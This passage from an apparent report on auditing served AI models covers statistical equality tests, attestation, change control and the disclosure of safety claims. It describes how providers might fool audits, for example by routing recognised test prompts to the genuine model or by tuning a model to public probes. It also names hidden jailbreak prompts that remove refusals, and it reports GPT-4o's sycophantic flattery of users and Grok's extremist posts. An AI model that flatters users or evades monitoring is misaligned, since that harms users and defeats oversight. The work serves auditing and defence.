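A reader may find the right evaluation but use the model through a different company than the evaluators did. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. A refusal rate measured on one service may not hold for the other, even though both serve the same GPT-5 model.

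Hosts may also store the weights at different levels of precision. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish this information for each model. Hosts can evidently disclose the precision, and customers choosing between them should ask for it.

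Hosts also retire the same model at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere's command-r-03-2024 stayed on Bedrock for 338 days after Cohere retired it. This can help a researcher repeat an old test, though the safeguards and serving software at the remaining host may differ.

Replicate's content hashes come closest to solving the problem. But a customer can't compute the hash from the model's answers, so an evaluator who has recorded the hash still relies on Replicate to run the files it identifies. Abraham and Bucknall therefore go slightly too far in concluding that the evaluator can verify that the served files are identical to the evaluated ones. The hashes do protect against accidental changes and against a host losing track of what it served last year.

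### Terms that restrict testing

Six of the nine companies have terms that could discourage outsiders from testing their models. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", although Cohere has the highest percentage score on the card, at 62.9%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services for competing products. Together AI's terms also prohibit benchmarking.

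It is debatable whether the broader clauses belong in the same count, since a university that measures refusal rates isn't building a competing product. Abraham and Bucknall reply that such clauses can plausibly extend to benchmarking, and note that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under one of them. News reports at the time listed benchmarking among the concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a university the same way. The uncertainty may still be enough to deter a small research group that can't afford a lawyer and needs to keep its account.

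The scorecard proposes a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest, alongside rules on when a provider must disclose a change. To qualify for the safe harbour, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. It would be better to notify the provider after the test, because a provider that knows when a test is coming could treat it specially.

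### Comparing answers with a reference

To tell whether two services run the same model, a tester has to compare many answers from each and ask whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, rather than look for identical answers to the same question. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared commercial services with their own copies of two open-weight models. The answers to 100 questions never matched exactly, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

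Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, with the same settings, and collects several answers to each. The test then measures how much the answers resemble one another by counting the positions where both have the same token:

distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the groups

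If both groups come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. Suppose the reference gives "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down", which match at three of four positions. The service gives "a dog sat down" and "a dog sat still", which also match at three. Across the groups, the four possible pairs match at 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1, so the distance is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4.

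To find out whether 4 is unusually large, the tester shuffles the answers into new groups and recalculates. There are three ways to divide four answers into two pairs, and the other two both give −2. The real grouping has the largest distance, but luck alone would produce that one time in three. With hundreds of answers there are far more possible groupings, so a distance larger than 95% of the shuffled ones is good evidence of a difference.

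In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed all of its tests, and the paper discloses this connection. These results are too old to guide a choice of host, but anyone can still use the method.

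Only the developer of a closed model has a copy to use as the reference. A customer can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did for three unofficial resellers. The same kind of test flagged one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" as different from OpenAI's. According to the study, passing the test wouldn't have certified a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

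This doesn't help someone who wants to compare the developer's own API with the model in the system card. But the reference can also be an earlier sample from the same service. If the original evaluators save a few hundred ordinary answers on the day of the safety test, anyone can later compare the service's new answers with the saved ones. Adding these answers to the baseline record would cost less than $1.

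### How a provider can pass the test with a different model

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat the available tests and found some easy to beat. Many models will name their developer if asked, but a system prompt telling them they are Llama often changes the answer. Models reliably answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or precision. A classifier that recognises a model's writing style did no better than chance at telling 8-bit copies from the originals. Benchmark scores also differed little, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scoring 77.8%.

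The two-sample test also often missed 8-bit copies. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20%, far below the median that Gao and colleagues reported, though their median also covers 4-bit copies and watermarks. The test worked better for larger models when all the answers came from the 8-bit copy, but it did no better than chance when Cai and colleagues mixed in answers from the original model so that only 20% came from the copy.

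Mixing in answers from another model makes detection more expensive, but not impossible. If a share q of the answers comes from the other model, the distance shrinks to q² times its full size, and the test needs roughly 1/q² times as many answers. For q = 0.2 that is 25 times as many, so an audit that cost $0.93 would cost about $23. For q = 0.8%, the share of requests Anthropic misrouted in early August 2025, the audit would need about 15,600 times as many answers and cost roughly $14,500.

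A more sensitive check uses log probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each token on a logarithmic scale. Even small changes to the weights alter them, but they also vary slightly between types of chip. In March 2025 OpenAI returned log probabilities for the top 20 tokens, and Anthropic returned none. A provider can avoid such checks by no longer returning log probabilities.

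A provider can also recognise the test. If a prompt comes from a known benchmark, or arrives ten times in a row, the provider can send it to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary users' questions and sends each one only once. For each question, the tester generates 100 answers with a local copy of the model, scores every answer, including the service's, by how typical its words are for that model, and finds where the service's answer ranks. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the service answers 100 questions and 30 of its answers land in the bottom tenth, where about ten should, it is probably running something else.

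Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with a budget of 100 requests each. The scores below are each test's power, averaged over every share of substituted answers from 0 to 100%:

| Undisclosed change | Rank test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
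| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.89–0.90 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86–0.89 | 0.75–0.82 |

A hidden system prompt that makes the model ignore its refusals is much more dangerous than 8-bit rounding and much easier to detect. Both tests mostly miss 8-bit copies, but those copies have usually kept refusal rates close to the original's. The rank test needs a local copy of the model, so it works only for open-weight models. It is unclear how well the test would perform against a provider that knows how it works.

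### Watching for changes with near-tied tokens

All of these comparisons need too many requests to repeat every hour for every model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of requests by using what they call border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response.

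A simplified case with two tokens shows why this works. Let g be the gap between the tokens' scores and τ the temperature. The model picks the higher-scoring token with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ))

If an update shifts the gap by a small amount d, the evidence from each answer is proportional to

d² × p(1 − p) / τ²

At a tie, p is 0.5 and the expression becomes d²/(4τ²), which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than τ², so the evidence approaches zero. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, a tie gives 25d² and a gap of 1 gives about 0.0045d². The tester would need about 5,500 times as many answers to detect the same update with the prompt that has a gap of 1.

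Such prompts are easy to find. The tester sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different first tokens. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services in the study, which covered 131 endpoints and 78 models. Later, the tester sends the saved prompts again. If two tokens used to be equally likely, an unchanged model has only a 0.2% chance (2 × 0.5¹⁰) of giving the same one ten times in a row.

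The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest one that uses only the text of the answers. Chauvin and colleagues recount three occasions in 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts, and the method could have been useful then. However, it only detects changes made after the first measurement, so someone who starts monitoring a month after the evaluation can't tell whether the served model changed during that month.

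A monitor this sensitive may also flag new chips or compilers. Ristea and Mavroudis think that providers' servers vary enough to defeat methods that treat every change in the answers as a change of model. Their only evidence is that OpenAI's backend labels change. A tester can collect the first measurements over several days so that the reference includes the ordinary variation between servers.

### Public and private probes

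A probe is a prompt that a tester sends to identify the model. If the probes are public, other people can repeat the check and see whether the tester made a mistake. But the provider can read them too and adjust a new model until it gives the old model's answers to exactly those prompts.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the probes into a public set and a private set that the tester replaces over time. If results change on the private probes but not on the public ones, the provider may have adapted to the public set. The two sets should contain similar prompts, since otherwise an ordinary update could affect only one set. Testers also need to spread private probes over different accounts, locations and times of day, because a hundred unusual requests from a university's network are easy to spot.

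Private probes lose some of their value every time a tester uses them, because the provider can store every request it receives. Nobody outside the testing group can repeat the check either. A tester could publish a hash of the private prompts at the start and release the prompts after retiring them, which would at least prove that the tester hadn't chosen them after seeing the answers.

### What a detected difference means for safety

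A service can fail one of these tests for reasons unrelated to safety. Zhu and colleagues found that the two-sample test always flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's hosting service, while the rank test rarely did. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers put the space back, the two-sample test flagged it only about 21% of the time.

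A larger distance also doesn't always mean a worse model. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between services with the difference in their scores on a programming test, and found that distance explained about 39% of the variation in score differences. Two versions were sometimes far apart because both failed nearly every task, but in different ways.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A service can pass a test on ordinary questions even though its refusals have changed. In Kaya's experiment with rounding errors, Llama's compliance with jailbreaks changed, but its predictions of ordinary text barely did. A misuse classifier reacts only to requests that look dangerous, so a provider could switch it off without changing any answers to ordinary questions.

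It therefore makes sense to use a cheap test to detect changes and a safety test to check whether they affect safety. A hospital whose monitor detects a change should rerun its own test conversations about self-harm, using its own system prompt, and should also rerun them occasionally when no change has been detected. The cheap test should include some requests related to the behavior the safety claim covers, though a provider may suspend an account that sends too many dangerous ones.

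### How attestation works

Attestation identifies the software and weights directly, so the user doesn't have to infer them from answers. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Cai and colleagues built a model service of this kind, which works roughly as follows:

1. The provider publishes the source code of its serving software, so that anyone can calculate the hashes to expect.
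2. The server starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, inside the protected part of its main processor.
3. The processor hashes the first software that this machine will run. That software then checks the rest of the disk, so the hashes cover the operating system and the serving program too.
4. The machine opens an encrypted channel to a graphics chip with similar protection. NVIDIA offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell chips.
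5. The serving program loads the weights and checks that their hash is the one recorded for the model's name.
6. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
7. The processor signs a report that connects the hashes to the program's public key.
8. The user checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and connects using that public key. Only the program in the report has the private key, so answers over this connection must come from it. In the version that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, the program also signs each answer.

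The weights can stay secret because the user needs only their hash. For a closed model, however, a matching hash shows only that the weights haven't changed. To connect them to a safety evaluation, the testers have to run their tests on an attested server and publish the hash from its report. A user could then compare that hash with the hash of the model being served.

The measured overhead is fairly small. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with and without the protection:

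| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

A commercial provider handles many requests at once and charges by the token, so the 3% loss is probably the most relevant figure. These measurements come from a small model on one chip, and a large model spread over many chips could lose more.

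Adoption has been slow, and none of the nine companies in the scorecard gave outsiders a way to verify what it was serving. Ristea and Mavroudis wrote in 2026 that commercial use would need a great deal of engineering and a key-management system, which AI services don't yet have. Providers would also have to publish their serving software, which many treat as a trade secret.

Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If the misuse classifier runs on another server, a valid report about the weights gives no information about the classifier, so a claim about refusals needs reports for both. Attestation also doesn't check whether the software works correctly, so it would not have caught Anthropic's compiler bug of 2025. Users still have to trust the chip maker, and a provider that controls the whole attestation system could still cheat.

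### What zero-knowledge proofs add

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, so it can't change them later without detection. With each answer, it sends a proof that it calculated the answer from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and it is practically impossible to produce a valid proof of a false statement. A provider could also prove that its settings were within stated limits.

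The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by MobileNet, an image-recognition model far smaller than a modern chat model. Researchers have since developed proof systems for language models, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large ones as substantial.

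If the provider signed all its answers and kept the records, an auditor could demand proofs for a random sample instead of for every answer. As with a sample of servers, 299 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that used the wrong weights for 1% of its answers. The provider must not know in advance which answers the auditor will choose.

### Which route suits whom

**For a researcher, statistical tests are usually enough.** The main worry is a routine update between the experiment and its replication, rather than a provider trying to deceive. On the day of the experiment, the researcher should save a sample of ordinary answers and a set of border inputs, and publish them with the results. Someone who later gets a different refusal rate can then check whether the service has changed. With open weights, it is simpler to run the model locally and publish the hash of the files.

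**A customer should start with the documents and the contract.** It can easily ask which snapshot the provider evaluated, at what precision the host serves it, and how much notice the host gives of changes. A large customer may be able to get these answers written into the contract, along with permission to run tests. It can then monitor the service every day and repeat its own safety tests when the monitoring flags a possible change. A customer that buys an open-weight model through a host should run a two-sample or rank test before signing, since a cheaper host may be serving a 4-bit copy.

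**A regulator has to allow for a provider that might try to hide a change**, because a failed check could cost the provider its permission to operate. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for such decisions, with statistical monitoring between formal audits. That seems right if the attestation also covers the classifiers and the router when the claim depends on them. Until providers offer it, a regulator could require them to name the evaluated snapshot. Its own testers could save the model's answers during the evaluation and use private probes afterwards. If those probes show a change, the regulator could send auditors to examine the servers.

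## Deciding which later changes end which claims

When a hosted model changes, someone has to decide which safety claims about it still hold. For example, a new system prompt in a chat app doesn't affect a claim about what a thief could do with the weights, but it may end a claim about how often the app refuses requests.

The procedure is short:

1. The developer records the change before it ships, including the configuration item, the old and new versions, and where and when the new version takes effect.
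2. It finds every claim that relies on the changed item. This is easy if the developer has listed the items behind each claim, and very hard if it hasn't. The search has to include claims about other models that borrow the result, as Anthropic's weapons assessment of Opus 5 borrows from Mythos 5.
3. It makes one of four decisions about each claim:
   - Keep it, if the change can't make it false. The developer writes down why.
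   - Retest it, if the change could make it false. A bridging test may be enough.
   - Restate it, if only part of it survives. The new wording covers only the users, dates or settings for which the evidence still holds.
   - Withdraw it, if it is false or nobody will do the work needed to support it. The developer tells the people who relied on it.

If the change ships before a retest is finished, the developer should mark the claim as open where readers will see it.

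### Major and minor changes

Engineers scrutinize some changes more than others. The US Department of Defense's *Instructions for Preparation of Engineering Change Proposals Utilizing DD Form 1692* (2018) divides changes into major (Class I) and minor (Class II). A change is major if it affects an approved baseline or pushes a specified property, such as safety or reliability, outside its limits. It is also major if operators need new training, if the supplier has to modify units already delivered, or if the item has to qualify again. Even a change that affects only price or delivery date is major.

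Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a government control board approves or rejects each major change. For a minor change, the government normally checks only the classification. If its representative agrees that the change is minor, the supplier can go ahead. Otherwise the change is normally cancelled or reclassified as major. This check takes little effort and makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by calling an awkward change minor. An AI developer could have someone outside the release team check its classifications in the same way.

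In an emergency, such as a hazard that could kill someone, the supplier can propose a change in a short message and send the formal proposal within 30 days. The handbook gives 48 hours as an example time limit for the technical decision. A provider that learns of a serious jailbreak should likewise update its classifier the same day and retest afterwards. Until the retest is done, every claim that relies on the classifier is open, including claims about subjects the fix wasn't meant to affect.

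The military criteria are too broad to copy directly because they include any effect on performance, which would make nearly every update to a chat model major. For safety claims, it works better to call a change major for a particular claim if it could make that claim false. The same change can then be major for one claim and minor for another.

### How Common Criteria certificates survive an update

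The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory evaluates one version of a product, and a national authority issues a certificate for that version. If the developer later fixes a bug, the fixed version has no certificate. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the standard's development board, describes how to extend the certificate to the changed version without repeating the whole evaluation.

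The developer first writes an impact analysis:

1. It identifies the certified version and all the evidence behind the certificate.
2. It describes each change in enough detail to show what it did.
3. It goes through the assurance requirements one by one and lists the evidence that the change affects, such as design documents, test records or the analysis of vulnerabilities.
4. It works out how that evidence has to change, and repeats tests where necessary.
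5. It concludes whether the effect on assurance is minor or major, first for each change and then for all of them together.

The authority reviews the analysis. If it agrees that the effect is minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's public listing and publishes a report of the changes. If the effect is major, the laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing any results that still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate. The new version then becomes the baseline for later changes.

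Whether a change is major or minor depends on how much it affects the assurance, which can be quite different from how much of the product it touches. CCDB accepts that no fixed method can classify every change, and says that a bug fix could be major or minor. Similarly, adding one sentence to a chat model's system prompt can affect the assurance more than running the model on a new type of chip.

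Several minor changes can together have a major effect. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's certification scheme, therefore asks developers to check the total difference from the originally certified version as well as the latest change.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can miss a gradual increase in harmful answers, as the invented K Chat shows. Under the rule in its record, a new version passes if the 90% interval for the shift on set T is entirely below +0.5 percentage points. Suppose each update adds three harmful answers per 2,000 requests, or 0.15 points, with a standard error of about 0.19 points. Compared with the previous version, every update passes, because the interval's upper end is about 0.46 points. But after four updates the app has gone from 8 harmful answers to 20, which is 1% of the requests, so the claim that it complies with fewer than 1% is false.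 A comparison with the original baseline would have flagged the second update, because the interval would have reached about 0.6 points.

Maintaining a certificate in this way provides no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation. For that, the owner can request a re-assessment, in which the laboratory attacks the unchanged product with current methods. If the product resists as well as before and the owner publishes the report, the certificate is extended by five years, according to CCDB's *Certificate Validity* (2021). If the product does worse, the owner must either publish the lower result or lose the certificate.

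Chat models need re-assessment too, but five years would be far too long to wait. The Common Criteria scheme also assumes that the authority can reasonably trust the developer's evidence. For a chat model, an outside auditor would have to take the authority's role and would probably want to repeat some of the tests.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to reverse the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, but they also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI accepted could be a safety problem. The model's name stayed the same. According to Willison, ChatGPT's GPT-4o had already had five major updates since its launch.

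The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' feedback, which probably made the flattery worse. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, some expert testers thought that the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI didn't give their doubts enough weight. None of its launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy.

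Like a functional audit, the change-control procedure could have missed the model's flattery if no claim mentioned it. Afterwards, OpenAI decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, which in effect added to the list of claims. A tester who feels uneasy about a model should also be able to open an item that someone has to investigate before release.

After a rollback, the old claims apply again only if the old configuration has been restored. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT‑4o rollback, OpenAI said it would also revise its system prompts and add guardrails. Claims that depend on the prompts or guardrails would need to be rechecked even with the earlier weights restored, so it is best to record a rollback as a new change.

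### Grok in 2025

xAI attributed two of Grok's failures in 2025 to the prompt and code around the model. On 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X, and the bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In July the bot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had been active for 16 hours and made it echo extremist posts by users. It said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

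If xAI's explanation is correct, the changes did not affect claims about the weights. Claims about the bot on X stopped applying when each change went live, and could apply again once xAI restored the earlier configuration. A log that listed only model versions would have shown no change either time.

As the May incident shows, the procedure can also miss a change, because someone who bypasses approval won't record it. xAI promised to require a review of prompt changes and to publish its prompts. Automatically comparing the running prompt with the approved record would also help, provided the person making the change can't edit that record.

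In another Grok case, from December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission and US state attorneys general responded. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it is still unclear which version produced the images and which later version was supposed to fix the problem. Outsiders therefore can't tell which claims the incident ended or whether any of them hold again.

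### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic handled a change to Claude Fable 5 more openly. The model launched with a safeguard against its use in developing frontier language models. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic updated the system card because it had changed the safeguard. A flagged request now triggers a fallback to an Opus model, as with Fable 5's other new classifiers. The changelog that Anthropic (2026) added at the front of the card lists what it did to the text:

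- It rewrote the description of the safeguard.
- It kept the discussion of model welfare concerns about the original safeguard, but noted that they apply to the earlier version.
- It removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier safeguard, because the footnote was no longer relevant.

In this report's terms, Anthropic restated one claim, withdrew another and kept the rest. The changelog doesn't mention any repeated tests. Most claims didn't need them, because the new classifier targets a narrow range of work, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. It shouldn't affect a conversation about self-harm, but it could affect a benchmark that includes training language models. It would have helped if Anthropic had said whether any of Fable 5's scores depended on such tasks.

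The same changelog corrects which model or effort setting several claims are about. Figures in three sections had "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and one benchmark result had "max effort" instead of "high effort". Anyone who copied a score from those figures might have credited it to the wrong configuration. Readers can see from the changelog that something changed, but they need an old copy of the card to read the deleted footnote. Developers could help by keeping every version of a card online.

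### Three triggers for disclosure

In these cases, the company decided what to disclose and when. Abraham and Bucknall argue that rules based on terms such as "material change" leave too much to the provider's discretion. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift beyond a set limit on a group of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
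| Drift | A shift beyond a set limit in the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tool access, computing budget per answer, or tokenizer | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed time |

The component trigger would have applied to the change to Grok's prompt in May and to Fable 5's safeguard. The GPT-4o update is harder to catch because the list of components doesn't include the weights. New weights that stayed within the capability and drift limits wouldn't set off any trigger. OpenAI's evaluations had looked good, so the capability trigger might have missed the update. The drift trigger would have caught it only if its prompts included the kind of personal conversations where the model flattered people. Adding weights to the list would close this gap.

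Any fixed limit also gives providers a reason to tune their models to the test, as public probes do. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this problem and say that rotating the tests and giving qualified outsiders private probes may reduce it but won't eliminate it.

That seems right, and it is a good reason to rely more on the component trigger. This trigger depends on what the provider changed, so there is no score to tune. It requires honest reporting and will also catch trivial changes, such as a corrected typo. But if the only duty is to log the change, a few trivial entries do little harm.

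Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They note that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already work under similar rules, but they do not argue that the risks are the same. They offer their numerical limits only as illustrations. The limit for re-evaluating an existing claim should come from the claim itself, as the margin for a bridging test does.

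### Applying the procedure to Model K

The table applies the procedure to the three claims from Model K's functional audit. The claim about set T (chemical weapons) runs until 31 December 2026 and holds with web search off. The tests on set U (breaking into networks) had web search off too. Each row describes a separate event:

| Event | Set T: under 1% | Set U: at least 97% | Weights: under 60% |
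|---|---|---|---|
| The developer renames the app | Restate with the new name | Restate with the new name | Keep |
| A new system prompt gives the app a warmer tone | Retest | Retest | Keep |
| A new classifier blocks a jailbreak | Retest | Retest | Keep |
| Flagged requests go to a newer model than Model J | Retest | Retest | Keep |
| Web search is on by default | Keep, but add a test with search on | Restate as "with search off", or retest | Keep, if the original test had comparable tools |
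| Free users get a 4-bit copy | Restate for paying users; test the copy | Restate for paying users; test the copy | Usually keep |
| The developer trains the weights further on coding | Retest | Retest | Bridging test, then keep or retest |
| Someone publishes a jailbreak | Keep, with a warning | Keep, with a warning | Keep |
| Someone finds a much stronger harness for chemistry | Keep | Keep | Retest |
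| 31 December passes | Withdraw or renew | Keep | Keep |

Turning on web search leaves the claim about set T true, because the claim specifies "with web search off". But the claim no longer describes what most users get, so keeping it without a warning would be misleading. Similarly, a published jailbreak doesn't change the measured rate on set T, whose requests don't use it, but it lets users get harmful answers that the test never covered.

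A change can also make a claim more cautious than it needs to be. If the new classifier only adds a block and leaves the old ones in place, it can't reduce the number of refused requests, so the developer could keep the claims about both sets without a retest. But a new version of a classifier usually replaces the old one, and then the developer has to check whether the claims still hold.

A developer does not need to run every test after every update. If the prompt, the classifier and the fallback model change in the same week, the developer can test the final combination once, as long as it marks the claims as open until then.

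### The log behind these decisions

The developer can make these decisions only if its status accounting records are up to date. Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, the other configuration work produces the information for these records as a by-product. A model provider should likewise have its deployment software update the records, so that nobody has to remember to.

The US Department of Defense's form also shows which details to record. It asks for the items that the change affects, any outside systems affected, the documents that need revision and the baseline. It also asks for the date or serial number from which the change applies, and for the final decision. For a hosted model, the log also needs the start and end of the rollout in each region, because two versions may be in use at the same time. Model K's log might contain:

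| Change | Rollout | Major for | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57: system prompt version 13 to 14 | K Chat; 21 September, 09:00–11:30 | Sets T and U | Both kept after a retest on 18 September |
| 58: classifier version 8 to 9, emergency fix for a jailbreak | K Chat; 28 September, 16:10–16:40 | Sets T and U | Both open on release; set T kept on 30 September; set U failed |
| 59: return to classifier version 8, with a separate filter for the jailbreak | K Chat; 30 September, 14:00–14:20 | Sets T and U | Both kept, because the filter can only add refusals |

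Someone investigating a harmful answer from 29 September can see from the entries that the app was using classifier version 9 and that the claim about set U was open. Each entry should also name the person who confirmed the classification and link to the test results.

Publishing the full log could help attackers, for example by revealing which jailbreak a filter blocks. Under the Common Criteria scheme, the full impact analysis stays between the developer and the authority, while the public gets a shorter report without the confidential details. An AI provider could likewise publish the item, the version numbers, the dates and the affected claims, and show the rest to an auditor.

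Abraham and Bucknall suggest some ways to measure how complete a public log is: the share of deployed versions without a changelog entry, the share of retired versions without a notice, and the number of changes compared with the number of documented updates to behaviour. Outsiders would have to monitor the service continuously to estimate these figures, because they can't tell from the log alone which entries are missing.

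### When the older model in a comparison has changed

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant. The older models' scores come from their latest versions, and OpenAI warns that these scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. OpenAI also updated its implementation of HealthBench, a test of health advice, and recalculated the older models' scores.

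Running all the models on the same test is good practice. But if GPT-5.3 Instant scores lower here than in its launch card, a reader can't tell whether the model changed, the test changed or the difference is due to chance. OpenAI could rule out some of these explanations by giving the exact version of each model and test.

The card also shows how a series of small declines can look. In one test, OpenAI used difficult prompts about sexual content involving minors and measured how often the answers were free of disallowed content:

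| Model | Answers without disallowed content |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 81.0% |

OpenAI tested for statistical significance only against GPT-5.3 Instant, and the 3.5-point decline from that model was not significant. The total decline since GPT-5.1 is 11.4 points. Some of it may be chance, and these figures don't describe ordinary use, because the test deliberately used hard cases without the system-level safeguards that ChatGPT users have. Still, the Japanese rule guards against this situation, and OpenAI would need to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.1 to find out whether the total decline is real.

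### Claims about retired models

A past measurement of a model, such as "Snapshot k-2026-09-14 complied with 34 of 2,000 requests per run", remains true after the developer retires the model. But the claim becomes unbound in Ristea and Mavroudis's sense, because the name now resolves to no model or to a different one. The developer should mark the claim as historical and add the retirement date.

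Claims about newer models that rely on the retired one need more attention. If the safety argument for a new model is that it is "no more capable than Model K", the developer should run any missing comparisons while Model K is still available.

Preserving the old weights allows such comparisons later. A developer with the old weights can repeat a disputed test or run a new test on an old model. If someone discovers a new kind of failure in 2028, the developer can find out whether training introduced it recently or earlier models had it too. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists.

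Restoring a product, however, takes more than the weights. To check K Chat's 0.4% compliance rate, the developer would also need the system prompt, the classifier, the output filter, the right snapshot of Model J and the old serving software. The developer may no longer have the same chips. Most of these parts take up little space compared with the weights, so it makes sense to archive the whole configuration together. A sample of ordinary answers saved at the time of the test would help show whether the restored system behaves like the original.

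Outsiders benefit only if they can get access. A developer could agree to reopen a retired configuration for an auditor when someone disputes an old result, which would cost far less than keeping every model in service.

After K Chat is retired, its users no longer need a claim about its refusals. But the archived weights are still worth stealing, so the claim about what they can do without refusals matters for as long as the developer keeps a copy.

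## What laws and safety frameworks count as the same model

A developer can decide that a safety claim no longer applies after a change, but a law or a published safety framework may also require it to assess the model again. These rules depend on what counts as "the same model", which usually covers much more than a single configuration record. Under the EU's guidelines, weights from 2025 and 2026 can be the same model, and so can two products with different classifiers.

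Three changes are useful for comparing the rules: new weights under an old name, a new misuse classifier in front of old weights, and a higher reasoning setting. Any of them could invalidate an earlier claim about how often a system refuses dangerous requests.

The EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce these rules with fines from 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

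### One model from pre-training to retirement

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, in which it learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle". It therefore counts as the same model even if the provider retrains it to refuse different requests, improves its coding ability or compresses its weights to 4 bits.

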